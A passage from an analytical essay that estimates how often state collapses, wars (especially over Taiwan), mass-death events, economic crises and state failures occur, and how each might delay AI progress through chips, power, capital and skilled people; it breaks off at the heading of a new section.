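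Missing records can bias a collapse rate in either direction. States that left no trace make the rate too low, which is the problem Wand's model addresses. But when inscriptions stop or a palace archive ends, a historian may record a collapse although only the writing is known to have stopped, which makes the rate too high. A forecaster can show how much the rate depends on uncertain cases by reporting the results of counting them in different ways. Suppose a list has 100 endings, of which 20 were clearly collapses, 40 clearly were not, and 40 are uncertain. The share of collapses is 33% if the uncertain cases are left out, 20% if none of them was a collapse, and 60% if all were.

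Agreement between datasets is also weaker evidence than it looks. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, reviewed 127 works in cliodynamics, the field Turchin founded to build and test mathematical models of history. About 30% engage with Seshat, and Turchin is an author of more than a third. MOROS includes some of Seshat's records, so their agreement on aging states partly counts the same evidence twice.

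### Rapa Nui, the Maya and the critics of collapse

Some archaeologists think that the word "collapse" misdescribes most of the famous cases. *Questioning Collapse* (2010), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee in reply to Jared Diamond, stresses how often societies adapted and how many of their descendants are still alive. Yoffee had made a narrower claim in 1988, as Hartley reports, that collapse happens to the political apparatus of a state, while the society or civilization may carry on. Butzer also describes collapse as the fragmentation of a state, and Middleton endorses a similar definition. If they are right, many entries on a list of collapses record little more than the end of a government.

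The evidence has moved furthest in the critics' favor on Rapa Nui, or Easter Island. In the traditional account, about 15,000 islanders cut down their trees, ran short of food and fell into war and cannibalism in the 1600s. European visitors in the 1700s estimated the population at 1,500 to 3,000, which would mean that 10% to 20% had survived.

Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, tested whether the island's population crashed in the 1600s. They used the genomes of fifteen islanders whose remains collectors had taken to France by 1935. A sharp fall in population leaves a mark in the DNA of later generations, because they inherit their genes from fewer ancestors. The reconstructed population was smallest about 800 years before these people were born, around the time when Polynesians settled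 the island, and grew steadily afterwards. The team then simulated many histories, with and without a second crash in the 1600s. Histories in which only 10% to 50% of the islanders survived did not match the real genomes, and the best match had no crash. The method would have more trouble ruling out a smaller loss, such as a quarter of the population.

The size of the supposed population peak is also doubtful. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, used satellite images to map the island's rock gardens, where farmers spread stones to keep the soil moist and add nutrients. They found 0.76 square kilometers of gardens. An earlier survey had found at least five times as much, partly because it counted roads and lava flows as gardens. Applied to the new area, the method behind an earlier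 estimate of more than 16,000 people gives at most about 3,900 living on sweet potatoes. The paper's central estimate, with seafood and other crops added, was about 3,000, close to what early visitors reported. Satellite images don't show gardens that later building destroyed, though Davis and colleagues think the losses were limited.

Radiocarbon evidence gives weaker support to the same conclusion. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* found no collapse before Europeans arrived in any of four fitted models, but there were too few dates to choose between the models. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020) still use the word "collapse" in the title of *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*. Nobody observed the supposed crash in the 1600s. Writers inferred it by subtracting the visitors' count from an assumed peak, so if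 the peak was wrong, there was no crash to explain. The documented disaster came in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders and smallpox killed most of those who remained, leaving about 110 people. Moreno-Mayar told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that he considers the story of ecological suicide part of a "colonial narrative". For a forecaster, the correction is to replace the collapse in the 1600s with one in the 1860s that had a different cause.

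Newer estimates of the Classic Maya's peak population are higher than earlier ones. Researchers used airborne laser scans of 36,700 square miles of lowland to estimate a population of up to 16 million between AD 600 and 900 (Archaeology Magazine, *New Research Suggests Maya Population May Have Topped 16 Million*, 2025). A higher peak makes the later loss larger, and in the southern lowlands that loss included the abandonment of large cities between about 800 and 1000.

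But the Maya decline was uneven. Some states in the drier north grew while the southern cities emptied, which is one reason archaeologists doubt that drought alone was responsible. James, Carolin and colleagues (2025), in *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*, dated the northern droughts almost to the year from a stalagmite that added a visible layer every year. They found eight droughts of at least three years between 871 and 1021, the longest lasting thirteen. The last dated monument at Uxmal, a northern capital, is from 907, during a run of dry years, while Chichén Itzá declined at a different time. They caution that the end of monument carving probably marks the decline of a political system, not necessarily the departure of its people. They think careful water storage kept Uxmal going after its rulers stopped carving dates.

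A study of ancient Maya genomes, reported by Live Science in *Genomes from ancient Maya people reveal collapse of population and civilization*, found that the population began to fall around AD 750 but that no other group replaced it. More than seven million Maya are alive today. *Maya Postclassic persistence in the Birds of Paradise Wetland Fields, Belize* describes a community that lived through the same centuries by building on raised platforms in a river wetland near fish, game and fields.

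Critics of the idea of collapse are right that Maya civilization did not end, but the southern cities did lose most of their people. Physical evidence can reveal a collapse that no chronicle mentions. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* reports that a Neolithic population in northern France collapsed, and pollen shows forest returning to the region between 2900 and 2500 BC, which suggests that farmers had abandoned their fields and pastures. Forests had also regrown in southern Sweden and Denmark around 3000 BC, and researchers have found the same sign of abandoned land after the Black Death. The Neolithic farmers had no state, so lists of state terminations omit their collapse. Such a list also misses the fall of the southern Maya cities if it counts the Maya as a single civilization that survived.

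Historical narratives can include collapses that never happened and omit some that did. The best safeguard is to specify what supposedly declined, such as the area of occupied settlement or the amount of farmland, and look for physical evidence of the decline. By this test, there was no collapse on Rapa Nui, but there was one in the southern Maya lowlands. That collapse was regional and did not extend to the Maya people as a whole.

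### Who lost when states fell

Kemp argues in *Goliath's Curse* that written history exaggerates the harm of collapse because the people who wrote it had the most to lose. In his view, ordinary people often did better after a state fell because they escaped taxes, debts, forced labor and their rulers' wars. As Peace Magazine's review of the book (2026) summarizes his argument, the more oppressive the state, the more its people gained, and empires usually caused more bloodshed while expanding than while falling apart. Kemp gives Somalia as a modern example, which he considers better off without its dictatorship.

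Much of Kemp's physical evidence comes from skeletons. In several regions, people were taller and healthier after the Bronze Age collapses than before them. He doesn't extend this to every case. When the western Roman Empire fell, people suffered in the many regions that had come to depend on specialized production and long-distance trade.

But height is a doubtful measure of welfare. In a 2019 study of Roman skeletons, Willem Jongman, Jan Jacobs and Geertje Klein Goldewijk found that people grew shorter as the empire's population rose, even though their diet was improving, and taller as the population fell. The researchers blamed disease, which spreads more easily in crowded places with a lot of trade. People might therefore have grown taller after a collapse because the cities had emptied, whether or not their landlords had gone. Average height also leaves out everyone who died in the collapse.

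Stephen Harold Riggins, who reviewed Kemp's book for Peace Magazine, recommends its history but thinks Kemp exaggerates the harm done by inequality and says little about cultural works that give life meaning. He adds that critics have accused Kemp of portraying governments too negatively and collapses too favorably. Riggins also doubts that past collapses are a very useful guide to the future, and Kemp expects a modern collapse to be far worse than the ancient ones.

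This dispute matters less for forecasting AI than for judging how much people suffered. Even if Kemp is right that farmers ate better after the palace burned because nobody collected their grain, the scribes and metalworkers whom that grain had fed still lost their living, and sometimes their skills disappeared too. Chip factories and AI laboratories depend on concentrated money, specialists and trade, so they resemble the scribes more than the farmers. Sources biased toward elites exaggerate the suffering but may describe the loss of specialized work fairly well. A forecaster should correct for this bias when estimating how many people a collapse would harm, but probably not when estimating how much it would delay research.

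### Structural-demographic theory and the forecast for 2020

If researchers could predict crises, forecasters would not have to rely on average rates. The best-known attempt to predict them is structural-demographic theory. The sociologist Jack Goldstone developed it from studies of revolutions and state breakdown between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, and Turchin later turned it into mathematical models. The theory divides a society into the general population, the elites and the state, and tracks the pressure on each.

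Hoyer and colleagues describe a typical cycle. While a society expands, its institutions work tolerably well for most people. Then growth slows but the population keeps rising, wages fall, and the owners of land and businesses get rich from cheap labor. Wealthy and ambitious people multiply faster than the high positions they want, which Turchin calls *elite overproduction*, and they compete more fiercely. Elites also use their influence to keep their own taxes low, which leaves the government short of money and authority. At that point a riot, a famine or an assassination can set off major unrest. Researchers combine measures of the three pressures (falling living standards, competition among elites and the state's financial distress) into a single score, the *Political Stress Indicator*. A higher score means a crisis is more likely, but the theory doesn't predict its form or severity.

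In February 2010 Turchin warned in a one-page letter to *Nature* that the next decade would bring growing political instability in the United States and western Europe. He and Andrey Korotayev judged in 2020 that the forecast had been correct. Hoyer, Turchin and colleagues call it "lamentably accurate", but they describe it as predicting a host of crises across the Global North in 2020. Their version covers a single year and a larger area than the original warning, so the 2010 version is the better one to use when scoring the forecast.

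Even on that version, one success is limited evidence. Suppose that in 2010 someone gave the theory a 25% chance of being right. If it was right, they thought rising unrest in the next decade was 90% likely, and if it was wrong, 50% likely, since unrest often rises for other reasons. After a decade of rising unrest, Bayes' rule gives

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.375

so their confidence should rise from 25% to about 38%. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos make the same point in words: a single forecast can't validate a research program. They found that structural-demographic theory was the largest topic in cliodynamics, with about 35 of the 127 works, but that researchers applied the theory far more often than they tested it.

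Critics have raised more basic objections. The historian Olivier Hekster argues that coincidence and the scale of analysis limit the search for regular patterns in history. Lempert doubts that researchers can measure the key variables consistently, and the Egyptologist John Baines warns that comparisons that ignore local context can hide as much as they reveal. Turchin replies that large populations can be regular even when individuals are unpredictable, much as the laws of heat emerge from the random motion of molecules. This is a fair answer in principle, but physicists can repeat their experiments, while historians have only a few hundred well-documented states to study.

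Bennett's simulation is among the more ambitious attempts to meet that standard. A simulated state that can no longer expand keeps producing warriors, and splits in a civil war once some region holds 85% of the warriors it can support. The model roughly reproduces how many states there were, how long they lasted and where they spread over 3,000 years. But Bennett had to enter the dates and places of key military and farming advances from the historical record, which makes fitting the past easier than predicting the future.

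In CrisisDB, the pressures before a crisis appear more regular than what follows. Hoyer and colleagues compare the pattern to a ginkgo leaf, with a narrow stem and a wide blade. They scored each crisis by how many of fifteen destructive outcomes occurred, such as civil war or heavy loss of life, and the scores varied widely. Reforms prevented the worst in a few cases, such as England in the early and middle nineteenth century and Russia under Alexander II. The database doesn't include quiet periods, so it can't show how often the same pressures built up and then eased without trouble. The theory is therefore probably less reliable for predicting crises than it looks in hindsight.

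A forecaster who gives the theory some credit should therefore change the chance of a crisis but not the chance that a crisis ends in collapse. If the warning signs seem to double the normal crisis rate, the collapse rate implied by CrisisDB also doubles, to about 0.03–0.1% a year.

### A worked correction

The largest correction to Arbesman's 0.45% a year is for endings that were not collapses. Suppose that a state can end either by collapse or in some other way, and that each has a constant hazard. The two hazards add up to the total *h*, so if a share *q* of past endings were collapses, the hazard of collapse is *qh*. The chance of a collapse within *t* years, provided that no other kind of ending comes first, is

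1 − exp(−qht)

Nobody has published *q* for Taagepera's empires or for MOROS, but other evidence gives rough limits. CrisisDB and Turchin's cycles imply a collapse rate of 0.02% to 0.05% a year, which is 4% to 11% of 0.45% and gives a lower limit. For an upper limit, Peace Magazine reports Kemp's count that 50 of the 202 states that existed in 1816 have disappeared, 35 of them (70%) violently. This is probably too high, because many violent endings were conquests that left the cities and farms working. However, a state can also lose much of its economy without a war, as the Soviet Union did.

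| Share of endings that were collapses | Collapse rate per year | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 0.11% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 0.23% | 2.2% | 11% |
| 70% | 0.32% | 3.1% | 15% |
| 100% (no correction) | 0.45% | 4.4% | 20% |

Accounting for states missing from the record brings the estimated risk back up. If the true rate of termination is 0.63%, as in the illustration of Wand's model, every yearly rate in the table rises by 40%, and a share of 25% gives a ten-year risk of 1.6% instead of 1.1%.

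The choice of *q* changes the result by a factor of fourteen, while the constant rates from different datasets range only from 0.34% to 0.46% a year. Separating collapses from other endings would therefore be more useful than looking for a better list. Doing this for even the 41 empires in Taagepera's table would help. If ten of them had collapsed, sampling error would still leave the true share anywhere from about 14% to 39%, but the ten-year risk would narrow to between 0.6% and 1.7%.

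## Modern disruptions that could delay AI, and how often they occur

State collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for a delay to AI. During the Cultural Revolution, China's universities stopped admitting students in 1966, and the national entrance exam did not return until 1977, but the state survived. The German state collapsed in 1945, yet many of its rocket engineers were soon working for the United States or the Soviet Union. To estimate how often delays occur, a forecaster should therefore identify what AI research depends on and find out how often those things have been lost.

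### What AI development depends on

Frontier AI development needs advanced chips, electricity, data centers, capital and skilled people. An input with few suppliers is easier to lose. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the number of suppliers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms. US authorities consider a market with a score above 1,800 highly concentrated.

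Market concentration scores rise steeply from finished AI models back toward the factories. In July 2026, the use of frontier models scored about 1,150, the same as a market split equally among almost nine firms. Cloud computing scored 1,410, with three companies holding 63% of the market. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, scored 4,174 because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of it. Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory chips into a working processor, scored 8,100 because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does 90% of it. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.

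A high score does not always mean that a loss would last long. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. It banned exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. But many countries have aluminum ore, which yields gallium as a byproduct, so they could produce gallium if they built the plants. Akimitsu also points out that since such an input makes up so little of the final product's cost, a higher price hardly matters, and the danger is losing the supply altogether.

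The table gives the main kinds of event that could cut off each input. The lengths are rough judgments.

| Input | Suppliers in 2026 | What could cut it off | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Mostly TSMC's factories in Taiwan | War, blockade | Two to six years |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies, two of them South Korean | War in or near Korea | One to several years |
| Electricity | Many | Fuel shortage, attack on a grid | Days to months |
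| Data centers | Mostly in the United States | Missiles, cyberattack, legal bans | Months to two years |
| Capital | A few large technology companies, bond investors | Financial crisis, lost confidence in AI | One to four years |
| Skilled people | A few laboratories and chipmakers | War, persecution, emigration | Several years to a generation |

In 2026 a war disrupted several of these inputs at once. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, most shipping stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas. In April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) examined the effects. Gas prices rose by about 70% in Europe and Asia. Taiwan gets 30% to 40% of its electricity from gas, but TSMC spent only about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue, so power prices would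 have had to rise more than tenfold to threaten chip production. The Gulf also supplies a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers, but chipmakers could probably outbid other buyers.

Iranian missiles and drones also hit Amazon and Oracle data centers, interrupting some of Amazon's services. Iran threatened to destroy a much larger center being built for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates. Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centers. The United States had 5,427 data centers of all kinds in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to the Taipei Times (2026). They are spread across a continent, so an enemy would have to strike many places to slow AI development.

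Epoch AI concluded that even many more months of closure probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI computing. Events since then are consistent with that view. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their AI forecasts to earlier dates. But the case offers only limited reassurance, because Iran is far from the factories that matter most to AI.

Electricity supply is more likely to limit AI's growth than to fail suddenly. Data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and may use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. A new power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid. But according to Stratechery, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in 2026 that the shortage was of chips, not power.

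Funding for AI can disappear without any physical damage. TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether the demand for AI was real, according to AmCham Taiwan's *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?* (2026). Customers showed him evidence that convinced him. Without it, TSMC would have ordered fewer machines, and a chip shortage would have appeared several years later. Gulf investors have reportedly promised up to $300 billion for AI. Epoch AI put the yearly flow at tens of billions, while total AI capital spending may soon exceed $1 trillion a year. Losing the Gulf's money would therefore slow AI only a little, but a worldwide financial crisis could slow it much more.

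Skilled people are harder to count. Several of the leading American laboratories are in or near San Francisco, and TSMC's engineers in Taiwan have much of the practical knowledge of chipmaking. Because AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, losing programmers would probably hurt them less than it would have a few years ago. It would also make the laboratories more dependent on computing power, and therefore on chips.

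### A war over Taiwan

A single event could do the most damage in Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the world's high-end chips, according to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a New York Times investigation. Handel Jones, who runs a market research firm, estimates that TSMC's Arizona site produces about 30,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month, while its factories in Taiwan produce 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers. SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026) reported these estimates in December. By these estimates, losing Taiwan would remove about nine-tenths of TSMC's advanced output. The Arizona chips are also about two generations behind the best from Taiwan.

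At first the loss of finished AI processors would be even greater, because the Arizona chips still travel to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans to change this. On December 4 it added $100 billion to the $265 billion it had already committed to the United States (Deutscher 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). The Arizona site should eventually have twelve plants, at least two of them for packaging.

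Replacing the lost factories would take years. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, and the factory was still increasing production in July 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The second was due to receive its equipment at the end of 2026 and the third in September 2027. TSMC did this in peacetime, with $6.6 billion in US subsidies and its own experienced engineers. A war would probably bring more money and faster permits, but the builders could lose those engineers.

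Published estimates of the delay range from under two years to decades. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on an AI forum, cites one estimate that rival companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would stay at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) predicts that building alternative supplies will take decades. The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. A rival might match TSMC's technology in one factory long before anyone replaced its volume, and a self-sufficient European chip industry would take longer still. AI depends on the number of advanced processors, and for that the Arizona record suggests a gap of perhaps two to six years.

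Existing chips would keep working. The world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and has reached the equivalent of 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 processors, according to the Taipei Times. At that pace it would reach 56 million a year later, an addition of 39 million. If production fell to a tenth of that, the total would be only

17.1 + 3.9 = 21 million

At the old growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world would have gone from 17.1 million to 21 million in about two months. A year without Taiwan's factories would therefore set back growth in computing power by about ten months. The delay to an AI milestone would probably be shorter, because laboratories would keep improving their methods with the chips they had. Many large technology companies also had enough chips to operate for several months, according to a 2022 industry report that Mickle describes.

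Most published estimates of the damage measure lost economic output. Bloomberg Economics put the first-year loss from a war at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world output, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. Output would fall by 40% in Taiwan, 23% in South Korea, 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States. The 2022 industry report forecast a fall of 11% in the United States and 16% in China if Taiwan's chip supply stopped. For a blockade, Chatham House cites a Bloomberg forecast that world output would fall by 5%, while the Institute for Economics and Peace estimates 2.8% on its site Vision of Humanity. Rhodium Group counted only the industries that use the chips, and estimated that they could lose up to $1.6 trillion in revenue a year.

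None of these figures measures the damage to AI. Bloomberg's analysts left out the effect of lower AI investment, and an earlier version of their estimate, which The Columbian reprinted in 2024, modeled the effects of chip shortages using trade data from 2018, when the AI industry was tiny. A blockade that cut world output by 5%, a fall comparable to the recession of 2009 or 2020, could stop nearly all growth in AI computing.

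Forecasters disagree about how likely a war is. In April 2026 the betting market Polymarket gave China a 20% chance of invading by the end of 2027, while US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade that year, according to Thornhill (2026). The survival formula converts the market's price into a yearly hazard:

−ln(1 − 0.20) / 1.7 years = 13% a year

This is probably too high. Anyone betting against an invasion has to tie up money for twenty months, which pushes the price up, and Bloomberg Economics rated the likelihood of war "low" and of a blockade "very low". A range of 2% to 10% a year seems defensible, though it rests on judgment rather than a count of past cases.

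According to the forum post, AI forecasters usually leave out a war over Taiwan or assume that AI would cause it. This criticism is fair, because China wanted Taiwan long before anyone worried about advanced AI. However, the post relied on forecasts that put superintelligence in the 2030s, and the shorter timelines published since then leave less time for a war to happen first.

### How often large disruptions happen

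The premodern rates of 0.34% to 0.46% a year measure how often any given state ended. Modern lists cover other kinds of disaster, some for the whole world and some for a single country.

*Mass deaths.* *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which implies about a 2% chance of one each year. The count draws on Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labor. With only 11 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. Steinhardt also found that the frequency of these events was roughly inversely proportional to the share of people they killed. He therefore estimated that events that kill 10% of humanity are a tenth as frequent, with a 0.2% chance each year, or about 5% over 25 years.

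Missing records probably make the older rate too low. The number of disasters appears to rise in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have reduced. Disasters have been unusually rare since about 1950. Steinhardt's wider list, which includes disasters that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, has nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century and only one in the second. He attributes the drop in famines to better food supplies and the decline in wars to American dominance. The better food supplies should last, but American dominance may not.

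Technological progress continued through the worst disasters of the past hundred years. The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity, and research on several technologies sped up. COVID-19 killed far less than 1%, and in its first year OpenAI released GPT-3 and DeepMind's AlphaFold made a breakthrough in predicting protein structures. A disaster that killed 10% of humanity would probably stall AI research for years, but none has happened since industrialization, so this estimate is untested.

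*Wars between great powers.* Great powers have clearly fought each other in six wars since 1815: the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870, and the two world wars. The total is eight if we include the Russo-Japanese War and the Korean War, in which China fought the United States. That is a rate of 2.8% to 3.8% a year. The wars lasted from seven weeks in 1866 to six years in the Second World War.

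No such war has begun since the Korean armistice of 1953. If the old rate still held, the chance of going 73 years without one would be 13% on the short list (exp(−0.028 × 73)) and 6% on the long one. The risk has therefore probably fallen, perhaps because of nuclear weapons, but the evidence is not overwhelming. We still can't rule out a rate as high as 4% a year.

*Economic disasters.* In *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (2008), the economists Robert Barro and José Ursúa defined a disaster as a fall of at least 10%, from peak to trough, in a country's output or consumption per person. They estimated that a country has about a 3.5% chance of entering one each year. The average fall was a little over 20% and lasted about three and a half years. Many of these disasters happened at the same time, during the world wars and the Great Depression, so worldwide disasters were much rarer than national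 ones.

The rate is probably lower for rich countries today. Stephen Broadberry and John Wallis, in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance* (2025), argue that economies became rich mainly by shrinking less often, and that faster growth in good years contributed much less. US output fell in about nine of the 76 years from 1950 to 2025, or 12%, and none of those falls came close to 10%.

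Engineers still developed nylon, radar and the jet engine during the Depression of the 1930s. But a few inventors and a company laboratory could do much of that work, whereas AI development now needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A fall in economic output of 10% or more would probably slow it, mostly by reducing orders for chips and data centers.

*State failures.* The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government, lists revolutionary and ethnic wars, sudden breakdowns of government and mass killings by states since 1955. Roughly 2% of countries entered such a crisis in a typical year, and many crises lasted several years. Most occurred in poor countries and partial democracies, so the rate for a country with a leading AI laboratory or chip factory should be well below 2%.

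Regimes change much more often than empires end. Cherif and Barley (2010) found in *Cliophysics* that between 1946 and 2008 the average autocracy lasted 10.65 years, the average democracy 10.2, and governments that mixed features of both about five. Those averages imply a yearly chance of ending of roughly 10% for autocracies and democracies and 20% for mixed governments, more than twenty times Arbesman's rate for empires. The difference comes mostly from the definition. A change in how democratic a country is can count as a new regime even when its ministries, universities and factories carry on, so the rate of regime change is almost useless for forecasting a delay to AI.

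### Whether disasters speed research or stall it

The Second World War is the best evidence that a disaster can speed up technology. The British built Colossus, an electronic machine, to help break German ciphers, and the US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables. Germany built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. But the war delayed other technologies. The BBC shut down its television service in September 1939 and did not reopen it until June 1946.

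Wartime governments chose which technologies to speed up, but they could do so only where materials, factories and engineers remained available, as in American electronics, whose factories were out of the enemy's reach. A government at war would probably make AI one of the first technologies it supported. Epoch AI expects that Taiwan and South Korea would cut power to other industries before their chip factories. A war that spared the chip supply might therefore bring advanced AI sooner, but a war over Taiwan would cut off the chips that governments wanted to buy.

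According to the forum post, if leaders came to see AI as decisive during a war, they might start secret national projects, which would speed AI up, and attack each other's chip factories and data centers, which would slow it down. The post argues that China's own chip production would probably suffer less than Taiwan's, so the war could also change which country leads.

Research has stalled in countries that were not at war. The Chinese state survived the Cultural Revolution, but political campaigns sent many scientists and students to work in the countryside. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia's government stopped paying for much of its science, and the number of researchers fell by more than half during the 1990s. In both cases, research lost funding or people for about a decade, and no urgent military goal made up for the loss.

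World science carried on because other countries were doing similar work. AI development has some of the same protection. Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 frontier models that Akimitsu counted for 2025, and American ones released 68. The count doesn't measure quality, but it suggests that a crisis in either country would shift the lead more than it would stop the work. Chip manufacturing has no comparable backup, so a disruption in Taiwan could delay AI worldwide, while a larger political crisis elsewhere might not.

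The rates in the table below should not be added together, because the Second World War belongs to three of the classes, and some rates apply to the world while others apply to one country.

| Class | Yearly rate | Typical length | Likely effect on AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event that kills 1% of humanity within a decade | About 2%, worldwide | Under ten years | Uncertain; past cases did not stop technology |
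| Event that kills 10% of humanity | About 0.2%, worldwide | Under ten years | Probably a stall of years |
| War between great powers | 3% to 4% since 1815, probably lower now | Weeks to six years | Faster if the chip supply survives, slower if not |
| War over Taiwan | Perhaps 2% to 10% | Two to six years to replace the chips | Loss of about ten months of computing growth in the first year |
| Fall in output of 10% or more | About 3.5% per country, lower for rich ones today | About 3.5 years | Slower, through less investment |
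| Year of shrinking output in the United States | 12% | One or two years | Small |
| State failure | Roughly 2% per country, lower for rich ones | Several years | A stall in one country, while others continue |
| Change of regime | 10% to 20% per country | Not measured | Usually little |

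## Whether global integration changes the rates

The premodern rates come from states that traded and fought with their neighbors but mostly grew their own food, and when one fell, others usually survived. Today's states share banks, grain markets, shipping routes and a chip supply chain centered on Taiwan. Integration could change the chance that a given region fails in a year and, separately, the chance that many fail in the same year. Many disagreements about integration arise because one writer means the first chance and another means the second.

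### Why integration might make collapse worse

Near the end of his 1988 book, Tainter predicted: "Collapse, if and when it comes again, will this time be global." He reached this conclusion in four steps:

1. In the ancient world, a complex society could collapse only in a power vacuum, where no strong neighbor could take it over.
2. Complex states now occupy almost all the habitable land, so no power vacuums remain.
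3. A neighbor will therefore absorb a failing state, or a great power or international lender will rescue it, or its own people will pay whatever it costs to keep the state going.
4. No competing state can afford to simplify alone. They all keep adding costs until one dominates the rest or they fall together, as the Mycenaean kingdoms and the Maya cities did.

If the argument is right, single states should collapse less often than they used to, but a worldwide collapse should now be possible. Events since 1988 only partly fit the argument. Somalia's government fell in 1991 and no neighbor absorbed the country, which contradicts the third step. Tainter was also writing about a world with two armed blocs, and one of them broke up three years later without bringing down the other. He didn't think a global collapse was close, because the major powers could sustain diminishing returns for a long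 time. Utah State University, where he worked, describes his current view as "measured optimism".

Kemp is more pessimistic, but his main argument is about how bad a modern collapse would be, and his reasons don't give a yearly probability. *'Self-termination is most likely'* (Carrington, 2025) reports those reasons. Elites tend to fight to keep control when a state fails, and some now have nuclear weapons. Most people have specialized jobs and depend on distant infrastructure, so they could not go back to farming as many Romans did. The threats have also grown. Past climate shifts that helped to cause collapses were typically about 1°C and regional, whereas the world now faces about 3°C. The point about dependence has the best support. About 90% of the Roman Empire's people were rural farmers, but more than half of humanity has lived in cities since about 2007.

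Kemp's closest precedent for the modern world is the eastern Mediterranean of the Late Bronze Age, where kingdoms and empires had close political and trading ties. The whole system collapsed within a century after about 1200 BC. Egypt and Assyria survived, though both lost power and territory.

The sociologist Miguel Centeno and colleagues argued in 2015 that a connected system can turn small disruptions into large ones. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) draw on that work in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*. They argue that connections protect a region from small shocks, because supplies can flow in from elsewhere, but also let large failures spread. They borrow the example of a hundred ladders leaned against a wall and tied together. Each ladder is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. They also argue that the world has lost diversity,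 since a few grain species, companies and countries supply much of its food, and that nobody could quickly bring back older technologies and skills.

*Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) argues that a crisis in the past usually left other societies unharmed and able to supply money, materials and knowledge for rebuilding, but that in a tightly connected world those societies may be in trouble too. The paper describes stresses that build slowly and then cause a sudden break, several stresses that strike one system together, and failures that cascade from one system to the next. It accepts that connections can also speed the repair of a local failure.

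Manheim (2020), in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, makes the strongest claim. If technological development continues indefinitely, he suggests, society will become so fragile that a shock large enough for complete collapse is almost certain. He starts with a system that needs all of its *N* parts. If part *i* fails independently with probability *Fᵢ*, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

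If a system needs all ten of its parts, none can be replaced, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the system has a 9.6% chance of failing. If two suppliers can substitute for each other and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 0.01%. Global trade creates both situations, because it gives buyers more suppliers but also lets one efficient producer take over a whole market.

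Manheim lists the assumptions his hypothesis depends on. At least one critical system must keep giving up resilience for efficiency, economic growth must not create enough abundance to make resilience easily affordable, and some weaknesses must stay hard to find. A collapse also requires many failures to coincide, through a chain reaction or a shared point of failure. His small example of the latter is from 2011, when a tsunami shut a factory in Japan and carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from it. But he notes that computer networks became resilient because engineers designed them that way, and he thinks the overall risk is "likely not yet critical". The hypothesis therefore gives a reason to expect the common part of the risk to grow, but no estimate of its present size.

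These works are not all independent of one another. Kemp co-wrote the 2025 paper by Arnscheidt and colleagues, which relies on both Homer-Dixon and Manheim.

### Why integration might make collapse rarer

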